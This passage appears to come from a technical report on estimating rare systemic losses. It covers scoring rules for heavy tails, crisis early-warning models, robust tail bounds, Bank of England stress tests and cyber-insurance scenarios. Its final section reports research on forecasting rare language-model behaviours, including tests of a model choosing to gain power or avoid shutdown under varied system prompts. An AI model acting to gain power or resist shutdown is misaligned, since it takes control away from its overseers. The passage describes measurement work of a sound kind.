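To prove this, let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. Let a third forecast, M, follow F with a small probability λ and G otherwise. M has the same tail index as F however small λ is, because the heavier tail dominates far enough out. Let S(A, B) be the average penalty of forecast A when outcomes follow B.

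- Outcomes drawn from M come from G with probability 1 − λ and from F with probability λ, so S(M, M) = (1 − λ)·S(M, G) + λ·S(M, F).
- Because the rule is proper, S(M, M) is no larger than S(G, M), which equals (1 − λ)·S(G, G) + λ·S(G, F).
- For the same reason, S(M, F) is at least S(F, F).

Combining the three lines gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The left side is the loss from forecasting M instead of the truth. The bracket on the right does not depend on λ, so the loss goes to zero as λ does.

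Suppose true losses above a cut-off follow a power law with a tail index of 3, and M gives a weight of 1 in 10,000 to a power law with a tail index of 1.

| Loss relative to the cut-off | True chance of exceeding it | Chance according to M |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 100 times | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The mean loss is 1.5 times the cut-off under the true distribution and infinite under M. Yet the analyst would need about 1.7 million independent losses before the two forecasts' total logarithmic scores differed by 1 on average. A difference of 1 means that one forecast makes the data 2.7 times as likely as the other does.

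Scores can still help compare tails. If a rival predicted a tail index of 1 outright, two or three losses would be enough, on average, to produce the same gap. But the theorem shows that a good score cannot guarantee that a forecast has the right tail. Brehmer and Strokorb add that analysts often want the tail index only as a step towards something less extreme, such as a high percentile of losses, which scores can assess. This helps only if the record contains enough losses around that percentile, and a 50-year record contains, on average, one loss at least as large as the 50-year loss.

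### Testing only the largest events

Two recent methods do not try to judge the whole distribution at once. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show that combining several scoring rules does not get around the theorem, then propose two separate checks above a high threshold.

The first check is whether extreme losses happen as often as forecast. The analyst divides the number of losses above the threshold by the number that the forecasts implied, and the result should be close to 1. The second check is whether the forecasts get the size of these losses right. For each loss above the threshold, the analyst calculates the forecast probability that a loss above the threshold would be no larger than the one observed. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

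The ten-loss example shows why both checks matter and how weak they are with little data. A forecast of one loss above 10 billion dollars every five years, with a tail index of 3, passes the first check because it implies ten losses in 50 years. On the severity check, seven of the ten probabilities are above a half and three are above 0.94, which suggests that the forecast tail is too light. But the standard test of evenness, which Allen and colleagues use, rejects ten values only if the largest gap from an even spread exceeds 0.41, and here the gap is 0.31. The forecast therefore passes, although it makes a loss of 100 billion dollars about 30 times rarer than the fitted index of 1.5 does. A test aimed only at the tail index would reject an index of 3 but not 2, and it would have to assume a power law.

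Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 places in central Europe. Two methods of correcting the raw forecasts had almost the same CRPS, and the one based on a light-tailed distribution was about 1% better. The severity check showed that its tail was far too light, an error that did not show up in the usual scores. The other method, based on an extreme-value distribution, did much better but not perfectly. At 15 millimetres of rain, its severity was consistent with the data (p = 0.83), while its frequency was doubtful (p = 0.04). The tests treat all forecasts as independent, even though one storm can affect many places, so their p-values are probably too small.

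The 15-millimetre threshold is roughly the 99.5th percentile, which leaves about 400 extreme events. Allen and his co-authors don't give a minimum number, but we can estimate one from the power calculation. Detecting that a forecast predicts half the true frequency takes about 16 actual events where the forecast implied 8. Detecting that a forecast tail index of 2 is wrong when the true index is 1.5 takes about 70 independent events above the threshold.

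*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) ranks competing tail forecasts by dividing each of the largest observations by the largest one outside that group and applying a proper scoring rule to the ratios. The method treats each forecast as the pure power law that its tail approaches. It would therefore give the mixed forecast M an index of 1, and a few losses would be enough to reject it. The difficulty returns if losses really follow the mixture, because the observed losses would then favour an index of 3 until the sample was enormous.

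One simulation study drew samples from two distributions with a true tail index of 1 and tested how often the logarithmic score ranked that index above 1.25, 0.83 and 0.67. With 1,000 observations, the score did not reliably pick the right index, whether the comparison used the largest 50 or the largest 250. With 100,000, it always picked the right index for one distribution, but for the other it did so only when the comparison was limited to a small share of the largest observations.

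| Independent tail events | Chance that the score picks the right index out of the four |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 50 | about 50% |
| 400 | 95% |

With ten events, choosing among the four indices by logarithmic score does no better than choosing at random. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that choosing the index with the best logarithmic score gives the Hill estimate, so the score cannot extract more from a small sample than the estimator does.

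In a comparison of five power laws on real data from 1,340 American car-injury claims, the two best, with indices of 1.25 and 1, were statistically indistinguishable. With an index of 1.25, the average claim above a cut-off is five times the cut-off, and with an index of 1 it is infinite. For claims without a lawyer, the best index was 2, so the combined ranking also mixed groups with different tails. Over a thousand claims were not enough to show whether the mean was finite, and the record of banking crises holds about a tenth as many positive losses.

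### What early-warning models can do

Tests have gone better on the separate question of whether a crisis is coming. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, identified periods when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three years, for either businesses or households. After such a boom, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. The study covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Crises Are Predictable* (2022).

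The 40% and 7% crisis rates describe the historical record and are not scores on unseen crises. But they are so far apart that observing ten independent booms as they happened would be enough to distinguish them with 80% power. A few decades of data could include ten separate booms, but not 800 country-years without shared shocks. Even so, a boom is a weak guide to what will happen in any one country, since more than half of booms are not followed by a crisis within three years.

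Beutel and colleagues tested such warnings out of sample. They compared a simple logit model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, with four more flexible machine-learning methods: decision trees, random forests (which average many trees), nearest neighbours and support vector machines. All used the same ten indicators, including credit, house prices, share prices and the current account.

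The main score was relative usefulness. When missed crises and false alarms matter equally, it is 1 minus the share of pre-crisis quarters that the model misses, minus the share of quiet quarters in which it raises an alarm. A perfect model scores 1, and a rule that always or never warns scores 0. The scores below are for methods fitted to all the data and tested on the same data.

| Method | Relative usefulness on the data used for fitting |
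|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 |
| Logit | 0.51 |

On the quarters held back, the order reversed and the logit model beat all four machine-learning methods, which often did worse than simply always warning or never warning. The result held for other scores, crisis lists and choices of indicators, and *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, the later published version, reports the same finding. The likely cause is overfitting. The data contain only 171 pre-crisis quarters, from 22 crises, and flexible methods can memorise them, so a near-perfect fit to past crises was a reason to doubt a model.

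The logit model would have warned many countries before 2007–08, but it would also have raised many false alarms. A usefulness of 0.51 could mean catching 80% of pre-crisis quarters and giving an alarm in 29% of quiet ones. Since quiet quarters outnumber pre-crisis ones by more than nine to one, fewer than one alarm in four would then come before a crisis. A regulator might accept that if its response to an alarm is mild, such as asking banks for slightly more capital.

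Much of this success consists of ranking quarters by danger. The gap between credit and its trend averaged 0.76 standard deviations above its mean before crises and 0.08 below it in quiet times. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter has a larger credit gap than a randomly chosen quiet one about 72% of the time. A model can rank quarters well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking does not require its stated probabilities to be right.

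These tests also leave out some of the events that matter most for a cascade model. Beutel and his co-authors kept only crises with at least partly domestic origins, because their indicators describe countries one at a time and don't capture spillovers between them. But a crisis that comes entirely from abroad is the kind a transmission model should predict. A Bank of England staff paper, summarised in Macro Hive's *Can Machine Learning Help Predict Crises*, used 2,499 observations from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016 but excluded 1930 to 1945. Excluding those years makes ordinary times easier to compare, but it also removes most of the Great Depression from the test.

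### Measures of systemic risk

Regulators also want to know which banks endanger the rest. Several measures use market prices to estimate this, and for the reasons above they are hard to test. CoVaR, one of the best known, is the loss that the whole system will exceed with a given small probability on days when a particular bank is in distress. Suppose the probability is 1%, and distress means one of the bank's worst 1% of days. The system's loss should then exceed CoVaR on a distress day about once in 10,000 days, or 40 years of trading. Distinguishing a true probability of 1% from 2% takes about 800 distress days, or 320 years of trading.

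Systemic crises are so rare that rival methods can disagree as widely as Daníelsson's five models of the Swiss franc did without any of them failing a test. In Espinoza and his co-authors' work on British banks, the measure based on market prices was higher than the balance-sheet model's for some banks and lower for others, so the choice of measure would change which banks looked most exposed.

Estimation error adds to the disagreement. With 1,000 observations, as in Daníelsson's simulations, the measured risk of two equally risky banks could well differ by a factor of 1.5, even when the model is correct. A measure might still rank the most dangerous banks roughly correctly, but an analyst can check a ranking only against a crisis, and all the banks in one country share the same crisis.

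### Crisis size is still untested

Early-warning scores don't depend on the size of a crisis. A model that gives a 40% chance of a crisis gets the same Brier score whether the crisis that follows reduces output by 3% or 60% of a year's GDP. A model can therefore score well on timing with any tail index.

Testing how well a model predicts the size of crises requires forecasts of size, such as the loss that only one crisis in ten should exceed. If that forecast is correct, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine crises in Beutel and his co-authors' test period exceeds the forecast loss. If larger losses were twice as frequent, the chance would still be 13%. Nine crises without a larger loss would therefore do little to rule out a forecast that had halved the risk, even if the crises were independent.

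Giesecke and Kim's test on corporate defaults comes closest, because it checked forecasts of the level of the default rate and not just the arrival of a crisis. But it includes no case in which most of the system failed, and no scoring method can make up for that.

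## Setting bounds and scenarios when the tail cannot be estimated

The crisis record is too short to test a forecast of crisis size, but an analyst can still put a bound on how bad the tail could be. A bound usually needs weaker assumptions than an estimate but gives a wider range. This section starts with the method that needs the weakest assumptions and ends with scenarios, which do not assign probabilities.

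### No crisis in n trials

Suppose n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of a crisis, have produced none. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest plausible p, the analyst sets this chance to 5% and takes logarithms:

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the 95% upper bound on p after n observations without a crisis is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher, a record without a crisis would have had less than a 5% chance. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

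Fifty years without a crisis therefore put the probability of one below about 6% a year, a return period of at least 17 years. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without a crisis. Dependence between countries also weakens the bound. Thirty countries without a crisis for 43 years would give a bound of 0.23% a year if they were independent, but 1.4% if correlation made them equivalent to only five independent countries.

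After n years without a crisis, the user may conclude that the annual probability is unlikely to exceed 3/n while conditions stay the same. The true value could be far lower, since a probability of zero would produce the same record. The bound also doesn't show how large a loss could be. If no loss in 50 years exceeded 75 billion dollars, the bound on the annual chance of a loss above 75 billion is 6%, and the bound for a loss a hundred times larger is the same. A year in which a central bank stopped a run counts as quiet, so the bound covers only crises that the authorities fail to stop.

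### Limits on exposure

Some limits on losses don't require statistics. A lender can't lose more on a loan than it lent, and an insurer's claims can't exceed the sum of its policy limits. The bank in the earlier example, with capital of 10 and loans of 6 to each of three other banks, can lose at most 18 on those loans. That is more than its capital, so the limit does not show that the bank is safe.

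Regulators can tighten the limit. International rules cap a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25% of its core capital, which is 2.5 here. The bank then survives the total loss of any three such loans, even if the three borrowers are certain to fail together. However, the cap doesn't limit exposures that the rules leave out, and the bank can still fail if its other assets fall in value or its depositors leave.

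A cap on losses and the zero-event bound together limit the average loss. In the ten-loss example, the chance of a loss above 75 billion dollars is below about 6% a year. If no loss can exceed 1,000 billion and at most one loss above 75 billion happens in a year, these large losses cost at most 60 billion a year on average. The ten recorded losses averaged less than 5 billion a year, so the unobserved part of the tail could cost twelve times as much as the recorded losses.

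### The worst distribution near a fitted one

An analyst who trusts a fitted tail roughly, but not exactly, can look for the worst distribution that is still close to it. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, start from a fitted extreme-value distribution F, which plays the same role for yearly maxima as the generalized Pareto distribution does for excesses over a cut-off. For each loss level x, they solve this problem:

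maximise P(X > x) over all distributions P with D(P, F) ≤ δ

D measures how far P is from F, and δ is the tolerance. The solution multiplies the fitted probability of every loss above x by one factor, shrinks the probability of smaller losses to compensate, and makes the factor as large as δ allows.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of D. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to F's. If P puts probability m on losses beyond x, where F puts a much smaller probability q, this adds roughly m·ln(m/q) to the divergence. For a power law, q is x^(−α), so ln(1/q) is α·ln x, which grows very slowly. A tolerance of δ therefore allows m to be roughly δ/(α·ln x), even when x is enormous. Losses beyond x add at least m·x to the mean, and that product grows without limit as x increases, so the worst-case mean is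 infinite for any δ above zero.

Blanchet and Murthy avoid this with the Rényi divergence, which averages a power r of the probability ratio and so penalises large ratios much more. The worst-case tail index is then (r − 1)/r times the fitted index. The table shows the worst-case probabilities for a power law with a tail index of 3 and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Loss relative to the cut-off | Fitted chance of exceeding it | Worst case, Kullback–Leibler | Worst case, Rényi with r = 2 |
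|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 120 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 280 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 1 million times | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 4.4 billion |

With r = 2, the worst-case index here is 1.5, so the mean is finite. In the ten-loss example, where the fitted index is 1.5, r = 2 gives a worst-case index of 0.75 and an infinite mean. The mean in that example is finite only if r is above 3, and the data provide no basis for choosing r.

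*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) derives the same Rényi formula and also considers the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest form, moving probability m out to a distance x uses m·x of the tolerance δ, so the mean can rise by at most δ. The worst-case chance of exceeding x then falls only as fast as 1/x, even if the fitted tail is exponential.

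Blanchet and Murthy applied their method to 48 years of rainfall in south-west England. The fitted curve gave a 100-year daily rainfall of 98.6 millimetres. With r = 2 and δ = 0.05, the worst-case estimate was 132.2 millimetres, which has a return period of about 670 years under the fitted curve. They chose r to match the upper end of the confidence interval for the shape parameter, and estimated δ from the distance between the data and the fitted curve.

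If the true distribution lies within δ of the fitted one, the 100-year rainfall is at most 132 millimetres. The 48 yearly maxima can't establish that the true distribution is that close, because a small share of a much heavier-tailed distribution mixed into it would hardly show in so few observations.

The method protects against some errors that standard intervals miss. In one simulation, Blanchet and Murthy drew 2,000 losses from a distribution that had no losses between 5 and 55. For most settings, the standard 95% interval for the 99.9th percentile was far below the true value, while the worst-case bound was above it for every setting. Cascades that are either small or nearly total leave a similar gap in the losses. But about 17% of the simulated losses were above the gap, and a record of only small cascades would not have produced a useful starting curve.

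### The worst tail of a given shape

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, do without a fitted tail. They assume only that beyond some point a the probability density is convex, which means that it falls ever more gently and has no bumps. The density of every common tail distribution is convex far enough out. They then maximise the average of a quantity h(X) over all densities f beyond a that meet four conditions:

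- the total probability beyond a is β
- f starts at height η
- f initially falls no faster than a slope of −ν
- f is convex and never negative

For example, h(X) could be 1 if a loss falls in a certain range and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a loss in that range. The analyst estimates β, η and ν from data near a, where there are more observations than in the far tail, and allows for the error in all three estimates.

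Lam and Mottet prove that a density made of at most three straight segments reaches the maximum or comes arbitrarily close to it. In some cases the last segment stretches further and further out and part of the probability escapes to infinity, so the method requires h to have a limit. It can bound the average payout on a policy with a maximum payout, but not the average of a loss that has no maximum.

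In their main example, they drew 200 observations from a lognormal distribution and estimated the chance of a value between 4 and 5, a range in which the sample had no data. The true chance was 0.21%. The generalized Pareto fit gave an upper limit of 0.11%, below the true chance, while the convex bound was 0.88%. They then repeated this with 100 new samples for several ranges.

| Range | True chance | Pareto fit: average upper limit | How often it covered the truth | Convex bound: average | How often it covered the truth |
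|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.21% | 0.39% | 62% | 1.0% | 94% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.012% | 0.055% | 51% | 0.43% | 100% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00035% | 0.010% | 37% | 0.23% | 100% |

The Pareto limits should have covered the true value 95% of the time. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) reports a similar shortfall for gamma-distributed data, with coverage between 65% and 90%.

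The convex bound was reliable, but for the furthest range it was more than 600 times the true value. We can see why it was so loose from a simpler argument. If a density only decreases beyond a, its average height between c and d can't exceed its average height between a and d. The chance of a value between c and d is therefore at most β·(d − c)/(d − a). In this example a is 3.1 and β is about 1.2%, so the limit is 0.6% for the range 4 to 5 and 0.17% for 9 to 10. For ranges of equal width, this limit is inversely proportional to d − a, while the true probability shrinks hundreds of times faster.

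Lam and Mottet also priced an insurance contract that pays for the part of a Danish fire loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. Only seven of the 2,156 recorded losses exceeded 50 million. The Pareto fit put the average payout at no more than 0.23 million kroner per loss, and the convex bound put it at no more than 1.99 million. They recommend the fit to anyone who needs only the order of magnitude, and the bound to anyone who needs a strong guarantee.

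The guarantee holds only if the density is convex beyond a. If a system's cascades are either small or nearly total, the density has a second peak, so an analyst who suspects this pattern should not use this method to bound large cascades.

### Why a missing tail matters more when tails are heavy

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how often the sum of several independent losses exceeds a high level when the analyst does not know the tail of each loss. They cut off the tails and compared the resulting probability with the true one.

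With light tails, an extreme total usually comes from many losses that are each somewhat larger than average, so cutting off the tail hardly matters. With power-law tails, one loss dominates the total, so cutting off the tail removes the event the analyst is studying. In simulations with a true probability of about 1 in 100,000, Huang and her co-authors cut off the most extreme 0.1% of each loss distribution. When the tail index was 2.5 or 4, the estimates missed nearly all the probability.

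They also derived rough formulas for how much data an analyst needs, though they caution that the formulas are not fully rigorous. For a sum of ten losses and a probability of 1 in 100,000, about 330 observations are enough if each loss follows an exponential distribution, but more than a million are needed if each follows a power law. Their simulation results were broadly consistent with this. With 1,000 observations, the estimates for light tails were already centred near the truth, while those for heavy tails were still far too low with 100,000.

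Bootstrap intervals vastly understated the uncertainty in heavy-tailed cases, because a resample can't contain a loss larger than any in the original data. An analyst with several uncertain inputs should therefore put most effort into bounding those that may have power-law tails. However, the losses in this study were independent, unlike failures in a cascade.

### The Bank of England's stress scenario

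When even a bound is too wide or needs assumptions that nobody can defend, an analyst can choose one severe sequence of events and work out its effects. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) explains how the Bank builds such a scenario for the seven largest British banking groups, which provide 75% of the banking system's lending to the economy.

The Bank of England starts its stress-test scenario with past changes in variables such as GDP and unemployment across advanced economies. It takes the first percentile of each, a change so bad that only 1% were worse. It compares the results with the 2008 crisis, then uses judgement to make shocks larger where it thinks risks have built up and smaller where they have already materialised. For example, it reduced the fall in house prices to 28% partly because British homes had become more affordable since the previous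 test.

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in British GDP | 5% | 6.4% |
| Peak unemployment | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Peak inflation | 10% | 4.8% |
| The Bank's interest rate | rises to 8% | fell to 0.5% |
| Fall in world trade | 20% | 14.7% |
| Fall in British share prices | 48% | 40% |

Using first percentiles does not make this a 1-in-100 scenario, because its probability depends on how the variables move together. The chance of two variables reaching their first percentile at once would be 1 in 10,000 if they were unrelated and 1 in 100 if they always moved together. The full scenario combines dozens of variables and several judgements. The Bank gives it no probability and stresses that it is not a forecast.

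Under this scenario, the banks' core capital fell from 14.5% of risk-weighted assets to a low of 11.0%, according to Mondaq's *Bank of England published Financial Stability Report and assessment of bank capital*. This suggests that the banks as a group could absorb this sequence of events, but it does not show how likely they are to fail or whether they would survive a different sequence. The Bank also calibrated the test assuming that banks would keep lending to households and businesses. That assumption is appropriate for deciding how much capital they need to keep lending, but it excludes the cash hoarding that Danielsson argues spreads crises.

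### The system-wide exploratory scenario

A second exercise, the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, examined that kind of behaviour. It began in 2023, and the Bank of England (2024) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results*, 2024). The Bank wanted to learn how these firms would act in a sudden market shock and whether their actions would make it worse.

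In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, yields on British government bonds (gilts) and sterling corporate bonds jumped suddenly, so their prices fell sharply, and a hedge fund defaulted. Firms under such stress need cash quickly and often raise it in the repo market, where they borrow for short periods against bonds. In the exercise, banks cut this lending to reduce their own risk, and some non-banks got less financing than they had expected, according to Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress*. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England’s First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default*, the system was resilient overall, but the shortfall could have amplified the shock under somewhat different conditions.

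No single firm's stress test would have revealed this problem, because each firm's plan was reasonable on its own. Lee Foulger, a Bank of England official, said more generally in *The SWES* (2024) that individually rational behaviour can combine to create risk. The exercise gives cascade modellers evidence about transmission under stress that records of small failures in normal times can't provide. But this evidence consists of what firms said they would do, and firms that expect to panic have little reason to tell their regulator.

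The results have had practical uses. The Bank found that the corporate bond market could "jump to illiquidity", with sellers overwhelming buyers. Its 2025 stress test includes a rise in corporate borrowing costs consistent with that finding. The Bank is also developing a way to lend directly to pension funds in a crisis, according to Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like*.

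Scenario designers tend to draw on the last crisis. The Bank of England benchmarks its stress test to 2008, and its exploratory scenario resembled the gilt crash of September 2022, though it changed important details of both. In 2022 some pension schemes raised cash by selling overseas assets, so the Bank made the new shock global, which left them less able to do so. Its stress test combined a recession about as deep as that of 2008 with rising interest rates instead of falling ones. Another way to rely less on the last crisis is the reverse stress test, in which a bank starts from its own failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it.

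Such remedies still depend on what scenario designers can imagine. Brinley Codd and Gimber expect that very few people will have identified the trigger of the next crisis. A scenario can still be useful if it exposes a weakness, such as too much reliance on repo lending, that many triggers could turn into a crisis.

### Cyber-catastrophe insurance

Cyber insurers have to price catastrophes that have hardly any historical record. Their usual benchmark is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Twenty-five years without a larger event would show only that the probability of one is below 12% a year. It would take 600 years without one to show that such events happen less than once in 200 years, and both the software and the attackers would have changed long before then.

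The industry therefore began with scenarios. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has published several with outside partners.

| Year | Scenario | Estimated economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Malware damages generators and cuts power to 93 million people in the United States | 243 billion to more than 1 trillion dollars |
| 2017 | Hackers disrupt a major cloud-computing provider | 15 to 121 billion dollars |
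| 2023 | An attack disrupts a major payments system | 2.2 to 16 trillion dollars over five years |

Insured losses would be much smaller, because many victims have no cover and policies have limits. Lloyd's put them at 21 to 71 billion dollars for the power cut.

Specialist modelling firms assign probabilities to such scenarios. For a cloud outage, a modeller identifies which insured companies use the provider, assumes how long the outage lasts and what each company loses per day, and adds up the claims. The modeller then assigns the event a yearly frequency, based largely on judgement, and does the same for many other events. Finally, the modeller simulates thousands of years of these events to find the loss with a return period of 200 years.

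Suppose a provider serves a fifth of 50,000 insured companies, and an outage leads to an average claim of 1 million dollars per customer. Total claims are 10 billion dollars. If this is the only possible event, a modeller who gives it a frequency of once in 100 years will report a 200-year loss of 10 billion, and one who gives it once in 400 years will report zero. Both use the same scenario, and no record is long enough to show which frequency is right.

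Real models differ less than that, partly because they include many events. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared three leading models and found 200-year losses for the whole cyber insurance market of about 16 to 33 billion dollars. If losses had a tail index of 1.5, the 200-year loss in the highest model would be about a 630-year loss in the lowest. The models may share assumptions, so the true 200-year loss could lie outside their range.

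Loss estimates vary even after an event. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The modelling firm CyberCube put insured losses at 0.4 to 1.5 billion dollars, and Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put them at 0.54 to 1.08 billion dollars for the largest American companies.

Insurers also limit what they could lose. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. An exclusion reduces the largest possible payout without requiring an estimate of the probability of such an attack, although a court might later have to decide who was behind one.

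### Scoring the experts

A government can't use a scenario without a probability to decide how much to spend on prevention. Brinley Codd and Gimber reply that a false probability can also do harm. In the 1980s, investors relied on an option-pricing model to sell "portfolio insurance", which automatically sold shares as prices fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, which was nearly impossible under the model, and the automatic selling made the crash worse.

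If a decision still needs a probability, the analyst can ask experts for one and check how good their judgement is. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method. Each expert also answers "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

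Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If s is the observed share of answers in an interval, p is the expected share and N is the number of seed questions, the test statistic is

2N × the sum of s·ln(s/p) over the four intervals

The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two experts who have each answered ten seed questions.

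| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside expert B's 90% ranges, so B was far too confident. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for B's poor calibration, because A's calibration score is more than 400 times higher.

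Volcanologists and climate scientists have used the method for eruptions and melting ice sheets, where the record is also short. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on seed questions held back from the scoring, and found that weighted combinations usually did better than simple averages. But seed questions have to be about things people can observe, so they can't directly test whether an expert who judges ordinary cloud outages well would also judge a once-in-200-years outage well.

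### Decisions that a wide bound can settle

A wide bound can still settle some decisions. In the ten-loss example, losses above 75 billion dollars cost at most 60 billion a year on average. If the government weighs only average costs, a safeguard that would prevent all of these losses but costs 70 billion a year is not worth buying at any probability within the bound.

If the safeguard costs 2 billion a year, the bound alone does not show whether it is worth the money, but the government only needs to know whether the probability is above a threshold. If each prevented loss would be 1,000 billion, the safeguard pays for itself when the probability is above 0.2% a year. If each would be 200 billion, the threshold is 1%. Scored experts may be able to judge whether the probability is above the threshold even if their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

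Prices are harder to set this way. An insurer that priced the Danish fire contract at the convex bound would charge more than eight times the upper limit from the Pareto fit, and would probably lose customers to a competitor that relied on the fit. The insurer could still use the bound to decide how many such contracts it can afford to hold.

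## What can be measured in AI agent populations before any crisis

Populations of AI agents have no record of systemic crises, but researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on banks. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that writes text by drawing each next word at random from probabilities it computes. A company can copy such an agent thousands of times, restart it from a saved state, and log every message it sends or receives. Because the draws are random, each restart can end differently, and researchers can estimate the probability of failure from the share that end in failure.

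Restarts can also distinguish transmission from a common shock, which Giesecke and Kim could not do for corporate defaults. Suppose agent A sends agent B a wrong figure, and both fail. An analyst restores B to its state just before the message arrived, then runs it 1,000 times with the message and 1,000 times without it. If B fails 300 times with the message and 120 times without it, the message adds 18 percentage points to B's chance of failure, give or take 3.5. The other 12 points come from causes B would have faced anyway.

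Experiments so far have covered the start rate, common shocks and transmission. Their results apply to deployed agents only if those agents receive the same kinds of input, run on the same models and deal with the same partners as the agents tested.

### How often a single model fails

How often cascades start depends on how often a single agent fails on its own. If a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests and sees no failures, the zero-event bound puts the failure rate below 0.3%. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 daily failures.

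Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of the same tests. They measure each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer on the first try may still have a p of 1 in 500. Their forecast takes four steps.

1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
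2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. A share i/m of the queries scores at least as high as the i-th highest. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, by least squares.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory and corresponds to a generalized Pareto distribution, applied to the scores, with a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues chose that shape by analogy with how language models improve during training, and suggest testing the alternatives in future work.

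If the fitted line puts p at 0.1% for the top hundredth of queries and at 1% for the top thousandth, then each tenfold increase in n along the line multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Forecast p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

With only ten points, as in the ten-loss example, the slope could easily be off by a third. The forecast for 100,000 queries could then be anywhere from 7% to 21%.

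The big difference from banking is that Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts many times. They generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 harmful topics and split them into sets for fitting and sets that simulated deployment. Across fitting sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast misuse at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

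The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 50. If 72% of them missed by a factor of ten at most, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000. With 100 queries, the top ten are a tenth of the sample and may not belong to the tail at all.

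Jones and colleagues compared the line through the top ten scores with a lognormal distribution fitted to all the scores. The lognormal underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, against 34% for the line. As with Pisarenko and Sornette's earthquakes, the many moderate observations determined the fit, so it fit the largest ones poorly.

In a second experiment, closer to the situation of agents, Jones and colleagues gave one model 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. System prompts are the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice under any prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where none of the prompts used to fit the forecast had pushed that chance above one half. A model's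 answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

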